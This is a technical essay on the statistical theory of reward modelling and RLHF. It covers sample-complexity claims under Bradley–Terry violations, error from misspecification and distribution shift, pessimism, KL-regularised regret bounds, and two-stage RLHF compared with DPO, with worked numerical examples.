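Guo (2026) claims in *The Deterministic Horizon* that even a tiny violation of the Bradley–Terry model sharply raises the number of comparisons needed. The claim concerns ranking m items from comparisons of random pairs. Let Δ be the smallest reward gap between two items, and γ the largest difference between a true preference probability and the one that the best-fitting rewards predict. According to the thesis, the number of comparisons needed is of order m·log(m)/Δ² when γ is zero and jumps to about m²/γ² once γ exceeds roughly Δ/m. In one example, Guo advises a developer to collect about 15,000 preference pairs instead of 800.

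The two formulas are not directly comparable, since only the first depends on the gap Δ. In the proof, the two items that are hardest to rank have a true preference probability of 0.5 + γ, so a smaller violation also brings them closer to a tie. Telling a 50.1% preference from an even one takes about 100 times as many comparisons as for a 51% preference, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. This is why the second formula rises as the violation shrinks, even though people's choices are then closer to the model.

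The derivation also has a gap. The proof derives a requirement of log(m)/(4γ²) and equates it with m²/γ² by assuming Δ = 1/m. But neither expression contains Δ, and for 100 items they differ by a factor of about 8,700. A separate sketch in the main text bounds the information in each useful comparison by a multiple of Δ²/γ². That bound leads to a requirement of m²γ²/Δ², which grows with the violation, as one would expect. Ignoring constants, this requirement exceeds m·log(m)/Δ² for 100 items only when γ is above about 0.2.

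We can check the claim by keeping the gap fixed. If 100 items have rewards spaced 0.01 apart and labellers compare all pairs equally often, the average win rates of neighbouring items differ by at least 0.002 under the Bradley–Terry model. Violations of up to 0.0002, twice Guo's threshold, change each win rate by at most that amount, so neighbours still differ by at least 0.0016. Ranking the items by win rate therefore still works and needs at most about 1.6 times as many comparisons. Guo's formulas imply an increase of about 54,000 times.

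In Guo's simulations, a violation of γ = 0.01 raised the number of comparisons needed from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 items and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500 items. But the number then fell in proportion to 1/γ² as the violation grew. This suggests that γ also set the margin between items, so the simulations probably have the same problem as the proof.

Large violations can still greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. The Bradley–Terry model needs less data because it uses each item's results against all the others to estimate that item's score. If the violations are so large that results against C don't help predict whether A beats B, labellers have to settle every pair directly. For 100 items that means 4,950 pairs, and for a fixed margin the total number of comparisons for m items grows roughly as m² instead of m, up to logarithms. This happens only when violations are at least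 about as large as the differences in win rate.

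## How much error remains as the data grow, and when does it multiply?

More comparisons bring a misspecified reward model closer to the KL projection, but the projection's own error remains. Pukdee and colleagues bound the total error for a reward class that does not contain r*, assuming that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Write r̄ for the projection. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error of r̂ on the reward gaps between new responses is at most

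(16/λ_conn) · [(4Rₙ + 6M√(log(2/δ)/n))/γ + ε²/γ²] + 2A.

The terms with Rₙ and n are the estimation error, which falls as 1/√n for many classes. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity of the reward gaps, M is the largest possible loss, and γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) the allowed rewards can produce. ε² and A do not depend on n. ε² is the average squared difference, over the compared pairs, between the true preference probabilities and those r̄ predicts. A is the average squared difference, over pairs of new responses, between the reward gaps of r̄ and r*.

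A is a real limit, since the error approaches A as the fit approaches r̄. The ε² term is often only a product of the proof, which expands the loss around r̄. Let D be the difference between the gaps of r̂ and r̄ on a pair, p the true preference probability and q the one that r̄ predicts. Then

L(r̂) − L(r̄) ≥ average of (q − p)·D + (γ/2) · average of D².

If the average of (q − p)·D is negative, r̂ can be far from r̄ and still have almost the same loss, though the ε² term limits how far. This average is the rate at which the loss changes along a small step from r̄ towards r̂. A convex class contains every weighted average of its members, so the step stays in the class and can't lower the loss, because r̄ already has the lowest loss there. The average of (q − p)·D therefore can't be negative, and the average of D² is at most 2/γ times the excess loss, with no ε² term.

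The difference can be large. Take the earlier reward that depends only on length, with an even mix of the two kinds of pair and rewards capped between −1 and 1. If half of the new responses are short and correct, a quarter long and correct, and a quarter long and wrong, the squared error approaches 2.27 as n grows, while the terms of the bound that do not depend on n add up to 38.5.

### When does the estimation error still fall as 1/n?

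Let u be the excess loss L(r̂) − L(r̄). On the n observed comparisons, r̂'s average loss is no higher than r̄'s, so u can be positive only because of sampling error in the difference between the two averages. That error is of order √(V/n), where V is the variance of the difference on one comparison. If we know only that V is below some constant, then u is at most of order 1/√n. But if V is at most K·u for a constant K, then u is at most about √(K·u/n), and solving for u gives a bound of about K/n. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, calls this link between variance and excess loss a Bernstein condition. A full proof has to cover every function in the class at once, so the rate also depends on the complexity of the class.

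This argument works even if the class does not contain r*, but it does need functions with nearly the same loss as r̄ to make nearly the same predictions. A convex class and a curved loss ensure that they do. Changing a reward gap by t changes the log loss by at most t, so V is at most the average of D², which is at most (2/γ)·u. We can therefore take K = 2/γ. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) gives the same constant in a more general form.

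The condition can fail if the class is not convex. Suppose the developer allows only two rewards for a long answer, 1 and −1, and long answers win 50.5% of comparisons. The expected loss is 0.01 lower for a reward of 1 than for −1. With 10,000 comparisons, there is a 16% chance that long answers win less than half of the sample and the fit picks −1, so the expected excess loss is 0.0016. If the developer allowed every value between −1 and 1, the expected excess loss would be about 0.00005.

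For any fixed share of wins other than one half, enough data settles the choice. The 1/√n rate describes the hardest share at each n, which moves closer to one half as n grows. At a million comparisons, the hardest share is about 50.05% and the expected excess loss is 0.00016, a tenth of its value at 10,000 comparisons. *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* (2014) describes the same effect for squared error and similar losses, where the constants in fast-rate bounds grow without limit as the truth approaches a tie between two best functions.

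Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not form a convex class, because computing the average of two networks usually takes a larger network. They may still learn at the fast rate. For squared error, it is enough that no weighted average of the networks in the class would predict better than the best single network in it. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) calls this condition convex luckiness, and a developer has no easy way to check it.

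Even in a linear class, the 1/n rate may set in very late. Let G be the largest reward gap the class allows. According to *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019), no method that returns a member of the class can improve on an excess loss of order

min(G/√n, d·e^G/n)

without further assumptions. With 10 features and constants ignored, the 1/n expression becomes the smaller one at about 90,000 comparisons if G is 5, and at about 490 million if G is 10. The distributions behind this limit are artificial, though. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, review an earlier result for normally distributed features in which the exponential factor becomes the cube of the signal strength, even under misspecification.

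Misspecification also changes the constant in the 1/n rate. According to *Finite-sample analysis of M-estimators using self-concordance* (2018), an effective dimension that compares the variance of the gradient with the curvature of the loss replaces d in the large-sample excess loss of d/(2n). In favourable cases, this effective dimension is still of order d.

### When more data stops helping

Suppose the squared error after n comparisons is 100/n + 0.0001. The first term is roughly what large-sample theory gives for 20 features when p(1 − p) is about 0.2.

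| Comparisons n | Estimation error | Approximation error | Total | Reduction from doubling n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 25% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 5% |

At a million comparisons the estimation and approximation errors are equal, so unlimited further data can at most halve the total squared error. The root mean square error would fall by only 29%, from 0.014 to 0.010. If the estimation error started at the same 0.01 but fell as 1/√n, the two errors would not be equal until 100 million comparisons, so it would take more data to notice the approximation error.

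The remaining error depends partly on what the developer trains the model to fit. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies numerical ratings when the true reward equals a member of the model class plus an unknown term that depends only on the prompt. The paper's bound for fitting the ratings directly includes twice the approximation error, however many ratings there are. Fitting differences between ratings for the same prompt removes the approximation error from the bound, because the unknown term cancels. The Bradley–Terry loss also uses only differences within a prompt, so it has the same advantage.

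### When the responses change

All of these errors are averages over some distribution of responses. Let P(y) be the probability of response y in the data that labellers saw, Q(y) its probability in later use, and e(y) the reward error. Then

Σ Q(y)·e(y)² = Σ P(y)·(Q(y)/P(y))·e(y)² ≤ C · Σ P(y)·e(y)²,

where C is the largest value of Q(y)/P(y), one measure of coverage. The squared error can therefore grow by a factor of up to C. Suppose some kind of response makes up 1% of the compared responses and 50% of those used later, so that C is 50. If all the error lies in that kind of response, an average squared error of 0.0001 becomes 0.005. If the error is the same for all responses, nothing changes.

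For pairs of independently drawn responses, the average squared gap error also grows by at most a factor of C, not C², even though both responses can be 50 times as common as before. This error is twice the variance of e(y), and a variance is no larger than the average squared distance from any fixed number. If that number is the old mean of e(y), the average squared distance is at most C times the old variance.

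In the worst case, the curve above becomes 5,000/n + 0.005. The estimation error, 5,000/n, is what we would have with a fiftieth of the comparisons, so 50 times as much data makes up for it. No amount of data reduces the 0.005. In polynomial regression experiments, *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) found that a change of distribution had little effect on the error when the model was correctly specified.

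Pukdee and colleagues used real preference data to measure the effect of changing datasets. They fitted a linear reward to 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested all four rewards on pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with labels from a strong reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test pairs (×10⁻⁴) | Average learned margin | Accuracy |
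|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

Training on another dataset lowered performance by 4 to 8 percentage points. The change of responses accounts for only part of this drop, because the datasets also differ in who judged the responses and by what standard. With only 10,000 pairs, estimation error probably contributes too.

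### Average and worst-case approximation error

Whether the approximation error must grow depends on how we measure it. Suppose we know only that the best member of the class has an average squared error of 0.0001 on the compared responses. Its errors could all lie in the 1% of responses that later make up 50%, and the class may contain nothing better. Any method that returns a member of the class would then have a squared error of 0.005 in later use.

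Worst-case approximation error is the smallest ε∞ for which some member of the class is within ε∞ of the true reward on every prompt and response. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind for rewards. If ε∞ is 0.01, the class contains a function whose squared error is at most 0.0001 under every distribution. The error need not multiply, but the fitting method still has to find that function.

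### How least squares picks the wrong function

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that ordinary least squares can fail to find it. In their setting, the learner sees inputs x with noisy numerical labels y and has a finite class F of functions bounded by 1. Someone then tests the learner on inputs from an unknown distribution, with density ratios of at most C. They prove that the squared error of least squares on the test inputs is at most of order

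C·ε∞² + C·log(|F|/δ)/n.

The proof first bounds the squared error on the training inputs by 3ε∞² plus a sampling term, then multiplies by C as above.

They also give an example in which the factor C is real. Training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and every label is a fair coin toss, so the true function is 1/2 everywhere. Test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1/C. Take C = 50 and ε∞ = 0.01, and let the class contain two functions:

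| Function | Error for x below 0.02 | Error for x above 0.02 | Squared error in training | Squared error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong everywhere | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000100 | 0.0001 |
| Wrong in one small region | 0.07 | 0 | 0.000098 | 0.0049 |

With unlimited data, least squares selects the function that is wrong in one region because its average training error is slightly lower than the other function's, but its test error is 49 times as large.

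The same thing can happen to a reward model. Suppose x is a prompt with two equally good responses, and the errors in the table are errors in the reward gap between them. For small errors around a tie, the KL divergence is about an eighth of the squared gap error, so maximum likelihood also selects the function that is wrong in one region.

Amortila and colleagues find problems with each of the other standard methods they consider. One is the star algorithm, which can average the two functions. In this kind of example, averaging still multiplies the squared error by about 16 at C = 50, and by more as C grows. Minimising the largest deviation from any label is worse for yes-or-no data. If the label is 1 a quarter of the time, the correct prediction of 1/4 is off by as much as 3/4, while a prediction of 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so the method picks 1/2.

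### Comparing functions only where they disagree

Their own method, disagreement-based regression, compares candidates in pairs. For each function f, it finds the rival g that beats f by the most on the points where the two differ by at least a threshold τ. The score of f is the largest value, over all g in the class, of

average of 1{|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ} · [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²],

where the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The method returns the function with the lowest score.

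If τ is set to 3ε∞ in the example, or 0.03, the method ignores every point above x = 0.02, because the two functions differ by only 0.01 there. It keeps the points below 0.02, where they differ by 0.06. The function that is wrong in only one region had won because it is exactly right above 0.02. On the remaining points it loses, because its squared error is 0.0049 and the other function's is 0.0001.

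The argument for larger classes is similar. Let s be a member of the class that is within ε∞ of the truth everywhere. Wherever a rival differs from s by at least 3ε∞, the rival is at least 2ε∞ from the truth, so s is the more accurate of the two at every point that counts. Apart from sampling error, no rival can beat s, and s has a score of about zero. The function with the lowest score can't lose to s by much either, so it can differ from s by 3ε∞ or more on only a small share of the training inputs, which shrinks as 1/n. Everywhere else it is within 4ε∞ of the truth. Amortila and colleagues obtain a squared test error of at most

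17ε∞² + (a constant)·C·log(|F|/δ)/n.

The factor C remains in the estimation error, where more data can offset it, but no longer multiplies the approximation error. The guarantee improves on the limit for least squares only when C is above 17. Setting the threshold to 2ε∞ lowers that number to 10, but the estimation error then falls only as 1/√n in the proof. The developer does not need to know ε∞, because a version that tries a range of thresholds has essentially the same guarantee.

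This method would be hard to use for reward models today. The indicator makes the score jump as f changes, and Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be computationally tractable. They prove the result for finite classes and squared error, and leave other losses to future work. They also report no experiments, so it is unclear how often real models concentrate their errors in this way. But the theorem does establish that when ε∞ is small, the multiplication comes from least squares and not from the data.

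A developer who knows the later distribution can more simply weight each comparison by how much more common it will become. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this for policies, whose response probabilities are known. Each pair's weight is the product of the two responses' probability ratios. The fit then approaches the best member of the class for the new distribution, but the bound on its estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight. That weight can reach C², or 2,500 in the example above.

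### Why has the error stopped falling?

Held-out loss may level off because of label noise, slow convergence or misspecification. Label noise alone leaves a log loss of 0.58 if the true reward gap in every pair is 1.

Two labels per pair are enough to remove the noise. Let y₁ and y₂ be the choices of two labellers picked at random, coded as 1 if they prefer the first response, and let q be the model's prediction for a pair that the model was not trained on. The labels are independent, so

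average of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) = average of (p − q)².

The result is the squared error in the predicted probabilities, without the label noise. In the length example with an even mix, it is 0.094, and estimating it from 200 pairs with two labels each would give a standard error of about 0.016. If the estimate is close to zero, the loss has levelled off because of noise, and the reward model is accurate on these pairs.

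If it is clearly positive, the developer has to separate estimation error from misspecification. Extrapolating the learning curve is an unreliable way to do this. For example, between 300,000 and 3 million comparisons, the curve 100/n + 0.0001 falls by almost the same factor as 1/√n. Extrapolating that rate would predict that the next 100-fold increase in data reduces the error tenfold, but the actual reduction is 25%.

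The gap between training and held-out loss is more informative. For a linear class and large n, the training loss is on average about d/(2n) below the loss of the best member, and the held-out loss is about d/(2n) above it. With 4,096 features and 300,000 comparisons, the gap is about 0.014. If the loss is far above the noise level but the gap is small, a shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause. Stopping a network's training too early can produce the same pattern, so the developer should rule that out first.

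Refitting with different weights on the pairs is a more direct test of misspecification. If the class is correctly specified, the original and reweighted fits approach the same reward as the data grow. In the length example they do not, because reweighting an even mix so that pairs of correct answers make up 75% reverses the sign of the learned reward for length.

| Check | Label noise | Slow rate | Misspecification |
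|---|---|---|---|
| Squared probability error from double labels | Near zero | Positive | Positive |
| Gap between training and held-out loss | Small | Usually large | Small |
| Refit with other weights | Same, within sampling error | Same, within sampling error | Can differ by much more |
| Richer reward class, same data | No gain | Usually no gain | Gain, if the class is at fault |

If a richer class does not help and the fits still disagree, the preferences may violate the Bradley–Terry model. Comparing three responses in a loop, with several labels per pair, can reveal this. Pukdee and colleagues also consider it a warning sign if the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one, which can be checked without new labels. The two responses are then not independent draws, so the model is not guaranteed to fit.

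All of these checks can miss an error that is rare in the labelled data. Suppose the predicted probabilities are off by 0.2 on 2% of pairs and correct on the rest. The average squared error is then 0.0008, but an estimate of it from 10,000 pairs with two labels each has a standard error of up to 0.0025. If all 10,000 pairs came from that 2%, the average squared error would be 0.04, at least 16 standard errors from zero. The developer should therefore draw the pairs for double labelling from the responses that the reward model will later score.

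## How does reward error turn into a worse policy?

Suppose a response is truly worse than a rival by 1 unit of reward, and labellers compare the two 4 times. The worse response wins at least 3 times with probability 6%. If 100 such responses each face the rival 4 times, about six will look better than the rival, and there is a 99.8% chance that at least one will. A policy that always gives the response with the highest fitted reward will therefore almost certainly give one of these worse responses. Most of the 100 estimates correctly rank the response below the rival, but the policy selects for large positive errors by taking the maximum.

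More data would solve the problem here. With 40 comparisons per response, the chance that any of the 100 wins more than half of its comparisons with the rival is only 5%. But this works because every response gets more comparisons. If a few responses don't, their rewards can stay as uncertain as ever even while the fitted reward converges on average.

### When the fit converges and the policy does not

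If r̂ is within δ of r* on every response, the response with the highest fitted reward is at most 2δ worse than the best one. Wang, Liu and Jin use a condition of this kind in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* to show that a reinforcement learning method that tolerates small reward errors on every possible sequence of actions can find a near-optimal policy from preferences. The d/n bound for linear rewards is weaker because it limits only an average error over the pairs labellers compared.

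Zhu and colleagues exploit this weakness in a problem with four responses. The reward has two unknown weights, θ₁ and θ₂, whose true values are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | θ₁ + θ₂ | −0.9 |
| B | θ₁ | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | θ₂ | 0.1 |

Labellers compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. The best response, D, never appears, but its reward equals the gap between A and B, so the data determine it well. The estimate of θ₁ depends on the single comparison of B with C. B wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted θ₁ is positive, which ranks A above D and B above C, so the policy gives A or B and loses at least 1 unit of reward. Its expected regret is therefore at least 0.27 for every n, which is more than the 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues state.

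The average error still goes to zero as n grows, because the misjudged pair makes up only 1/n of the data. At n = 10,000, with Zhu and colleagues' cap on the weights, the mean squared gap error in the unlucky case is about 0.0006.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. For a linear reward, the pessimistic value of a policy π is

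Ĵ(π) = (fitted value of π) − κ · U(π), with κ = C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

U(π) measures how poorly the comparisons cover the policy's responses. It is the distance between the average features of those responses and a fixed reference vector v, after rescaling the features so that the differences between compared responses have an average square of 1 in every direction. If the compared pairs never differ in some direction, a small extra term keeps the rescaling finite.

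In the four-response problem, if v is set to C's features, U is about 1 for D and about √n for A and B. Since κ falls as 1/√n, the penalty vanishes for D but not for A and B as data accumulate, so the policy eventually settles on D.

The general guarantee has a short proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights are among the plausible ones, so Ĵ never exceeds the true value J. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest pessimistic value and π_best the truly best policy. Then J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π_best), and so

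J(π_best) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π_best) − Ĵ(π_best) ≤ 2κ · U(π_best).

Regret therefore falls as 1/√n if U(π_best) stays bounded. This condition is called single-policy coverage because the data need to cover only the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can achieve regret of lower order than U(π_best)·√(d/n).

The vector v removes uncertainty that cannot affect the choice. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first weight. Without v, U would be very large for both, even though the first weight adds the same amount to each reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

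Pessimism also guards against choosing one of the 100 bad responses. One that wins 3 of its 4 comparisons has a fitted reward 1.10 above the rival's, with a standard error of 1.15. Subtracting two standard errors puts it 1.21 below the rival. A response that wins 30 of 40 has the same fitted reward but a standard error of 0.37, so it is still 0.37 ahead after the subtraction. However, a pessimistic policy also passes over good responses that labellers have rarely seen.

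The calculation of U does not carry over directly to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest a practical substitute, the penalty that developers already use to keep the policy close to the reference policy. That penalty helps, but for a somewhat different reason.

### Why a KL penalty makes the loss quadratic

With a KL penalty, the developer seeks the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = (average of r* under π) − KL(π‖π_ref)/η.

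A larger η means a weaker penalty, and 1/η is the β of DPO. The best policy reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(η·r*(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for r* and substituting the result into J gives J(π) = (log Z − KL(π‖π*))/η. The regret of any policy π̂ under this objective is therefore exactly

J(π*) − J(π̂) = KL(π̂‖π*)/η,

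an identity that Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, also uses.

Now let π̂ be the policy that the developer gets by using r̂ in place of r*, and let e = r̂ − r* be the reward error. Then π̂ is proportional to π*·exp(η·e). To see how the error builds up, consider the policies πₜ proportional to π*·exp(t·e), which run from π* at t = 0 to π̂ at t = η. Let K(t) be the logarithm of the average of exp(t·e) under π*. Its first derivative is the mean of e under πₜ, and its second derivative is the variance. Since KL(π̂‖π*) = η·K′(η) − K(η), and the derivative of t·K′(t) − K(t) is t·K″(t),

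regret = (1/η) · ∫₀^η t · Varₜ(e) dt ≤ (η/2) · (largest variance of e under any πₜ).

With many prompts, the same calculation holds for each one, and the overall regret is the average across prompts. The bound contains e squared, so a root mean square error that falls as 1/√n can give regret that falls as 1/n. It also contains a variance, so an error that is the same for every response to a prompt adds no regret.

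If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, with a true reward gap of 1 and η = 1, a fitted gap of 1.2 gives a regret of 0.0037 and a fitted gap of 1.1 gives a regret of 0.00095. Halving the error cuts the regret to about a quarter because J is flat at its maximum, so a policy slightly off the optimum loses very little.

Earlier analyses did not capture this effect. The usual argument, as Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, bounds the regret by the average of r* − r̂ under π* plus the average of r̂ − r* under π̂. Bounding these two averages separately gives a regret bound proportional to the error, or 1/√n. But π* and π̂ are nearly the same when the error is small, so the averages almost cancel. Zhao and colleagues instead derive a quadratic bound like the one above, with η in place of η/2.

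### From the reference policy to the trained one

The variance in the bound is taken under the policies between π* and π̂, but the comparisons usually come from the reference policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, connect the two. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, each of these policies gives every response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. The variance can therefore grow by at most a factor of e^η. If E is the mean squared gap error on independent pairs from the reference policy, the variance there is E/2, and

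regret ≤ (η/4) · e^η · E.

This limit on the probabilities also explains why the four-response failure does not carry over to KL-regularised policies. Such a policy never puts all its probability on one response, and pairs drawn from the reference policy include every response the regularised policy might give.

The exponential factor can still make the guarantee useless. With 4,096 features and 300,000 comparisons, E is about 0.07 for rewards in this range. The regret bound is then 0.05 for η = 1 and 13 for η = 5. Any two policies' average rewards differ by at most 1, so a bound of 13 rules nothing out. Reducing the bound for η = 5 to 0.01 would take about 390 million comparisons.

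The factor reflects a real effect, not only a weakness of the proof. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a bad response once in 10,000 draws, and r̂ scores it 2 units above a typical answer although its true reward is 8 units below. If r̂ is right about everything else, the penalty has the following effect.

| η | How often the trained policy gives the bad response | Loss in true reward |
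|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.006 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 69% | 5.5 |

The penalty protects the policy well at η = 1 but hardly at all at η = 5. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a related single-decision example in which a policy based on the unadjusted estimates fails even though the data cover the optimal policy.

### What the fast-rate theorems assume

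Zhao and colleagues (2024) avoid the exponential factor in η by collecting data twice. The developer fits a reward model to m comparisons of responses from the reference policy and trains an intermediate policy on it. Labellers then compare n pairs from that policy, and the developer refits the reward model to all m + n comparisons. The final policy has regret of order ε if, up to constants,

m = η²·D²·e^B·log N and n = (η/ε)·e^B·log N.

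Here every reward lies between 0 and B, and N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole reward class closely. D² measures coverage. It is the largest squared difference between two reward functions on any response, relative to their average squared difference under the reference policy, after removing the constant for each prompt.

The m comparisons reduce the reward error to at most 1/η on every response. After that, the policies between π* and π̂ give any response at most e⁴ times the probability that the intermediate policy gives it, whatever η is. Coverage therefore affects m but not n, the part that grows as ε shrinks. But m can be very large, because for a linear class with d features, D² and log N are both at least about d. With 4,096 features, B = 1 and η = 5, m is about 1.1 billion, while n for a regret of 0.01 is about 5.6 million. The familiar factor e^B means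 that larger reward gaps require more comparisons.

They also prove a lower bound of order min(η/ε, 1/ε²)·log N, so the fast rate appears only once the regret is below about 1/η. At η = 100, reducing the regret from 0.1 to 0.05 still follows the ordinary 1/√n rate.

Later theorems assume less about coverage. In Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, the learner updates its policy after every response and adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses, so it tries them more often. Over T rounds, its total regret is at most of order η·d_E·log(N·T). The eluder dimension d_E is roughly the number of times the learner can encounter a response whose reward it can't predict well from earlier data. For linear rewards, it is about d up to logarithms. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, this bound grows by at most half, while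 the √T in ordinary regret bounds grows tenfold. The theorem needs no coverage assumption, but the learner sees a noisy numerical reward for each response instead of a comparison.

Wu and colleagues work with comparisons and drop the bonus. In their method, greedy sampling, the learner refits the model after each round and uses the KL-regularised policy for the current estimate. The total regret again grows as log T, and with a fixed dataset the regret falls as 1/n. The bonus is unnecessary because the learner's policy always gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. That probability can be very small, so the bound contains a factor of e^η.

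| Result | Feedback | Coverage assumption | Order of data needed for regret ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Comparisons | Reference policy covers all responses | e^B·(η²D² + η/ε)·log N |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Numerical rewards | None | η·d_E·log N/ε |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 (online) | Comparisons | None | e^η·d_E·log N/ε |

All three results require the true reward, or the true preference function, to lie in the class. Two other results deal with the exponential factor. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) combines pessimism with the KL penalty and gets the 1/n rate from a fixed dataset that covers only the optimal policy. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) gives an online bound without the factor. This bound grows as (log T)² when η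 is small and approaches √T as η grows.

### What the fast rate leaves out

Regularised regret compares the policy with π*, which is itself a compromise between reward and closeness to the reference policy. Against any other policy π_c, the shortfall in true reward alone is at most

regularised regret + KL(π_c‖π_ref)/η.

If the best answer appears once in 1,000 draws from the reference policy, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9. The second term is then 0.69 at η = 10, and more data does not reduce it. Raising η shrinks this term but increases the regret bound. Even if coverage stays constant, so that the bound grows only in proportion to η, the total is smallest when η is proportional to √n, and it then falls as 1/√n rather than at the 1/n rate that the regret bound has when η is fixed.

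In other settings, 1/n understates how fast a developer can learn. Kang considers only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. If the best response always leads the others by a minimum margin, the expected loss from choosing the top-ranked one falls exponentially in n, because a small error in the reward no longer changes the choice. But Kang requires this margin for every reward in the class, not just the true one. If the class is convex and there are finitely many responses, every reward must then have the same best response, because some mixture of two rewards with different best responses would have a tie for first place. The theorem therefore suits a class of well-separated candidate rewards better than a class of linear rewards with freely varying weights.

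### Two-stage training or DPO when a class is too small

The quadratic bound does not require r* to lie in the reward class. It holds for any error e, including the approximation error that remains after r̂ has converged to the KL projection. If the fitted reward is within ζ of r* on every response, the variance of e is at most ζ² and the regret is at most ηζ²/2. With ζ = 0.1 and η = 5, the regret is at most 0.025.

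*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika et al., 2024) gives a less favourable result for linear reward models. If the true reward r* is not linear, the paper's regret bound for two-stage RLHF contains an extra term that is proportional to the distance between r* and its best linear approximation, and more data does not reduce this term. A linear bound of 2ζ would be 0.2 in the example above. The quadratic bound is smaller whenever ηζ is below 4, but it applies only to the regularised objective.

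For DPO, Nika and colleagues find that the developer can control the extra term by adjusting β, so that the bound still goes to zero as data accumulate. However, they assume that the class of policies DPO searches contains the optimal regularised policy. They are therefore comparing a reward class that is too small with a policy class that is large enough.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers all four combinations, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. To illustrate them, take the earlier example of a short correct answer A, a long correct answer B and a long wrong answer C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 0. Suppose the reference policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, labellers compare independent draws from it, and η = 1. In this example, the restricted reward class can score answers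 only by length, and the restricted policy class can change only the share of long answers. The reference policy scores 1.750 on the regularised objective.

| Reward class | Policy class | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 2.193 | 2.193 |
| Unrestricted | Length only | 1.781 | 1.776 |
| Length only | Unrestricted | 1.776 | 2.193 |
| Length only | Length only | 1.776 | 1.776 |

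When both classes are large enough, both methods find π*.

When the policy class is too small but the reward class contains r*, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. RLHF learns r* exactly and then finds the best policy available, which acts as if long answers were worth 0.5 less than short ones. DPO fits the same restricted policy to the comparisons and arrives at a difference of 0.30, which predicts the labels best but does not earn the most reward. DPO gives up very little reward here, but in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, it earned less reward than the untrained policy.

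When only the reward class is too small, DPO has the advantage instead. The length-only reward model gives B and C the same score, so RLHF makes both rarer, even though B is the best answer. DPO uses the same comparisons to learn that B is good and C is bad.

When both classes are too small, the methods return the same policy if the two classes express the same rewards, as in the last row. Otherwise, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues also show that online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes, can outperform both methods when the classes match. With a suitable way of drawing pairs, its training steps approximately follow the regularised objective, although the approximation gets worse when the policy fits the reward poorly. Online DPO would not help in the length example, because every length-only policy gives B and C equally often, so new pairs would lead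 to the same fit.

It is hard to say which row describes a real language model, but Shi and colleagues argue that a policy needs more capacity than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished answer. A policy writes one token at a time, and each choice has to reflect how good the possible continuations are likely to be, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. A reward model can therefore be adequate at a size where a policy is not. InstructGPT, for instance, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

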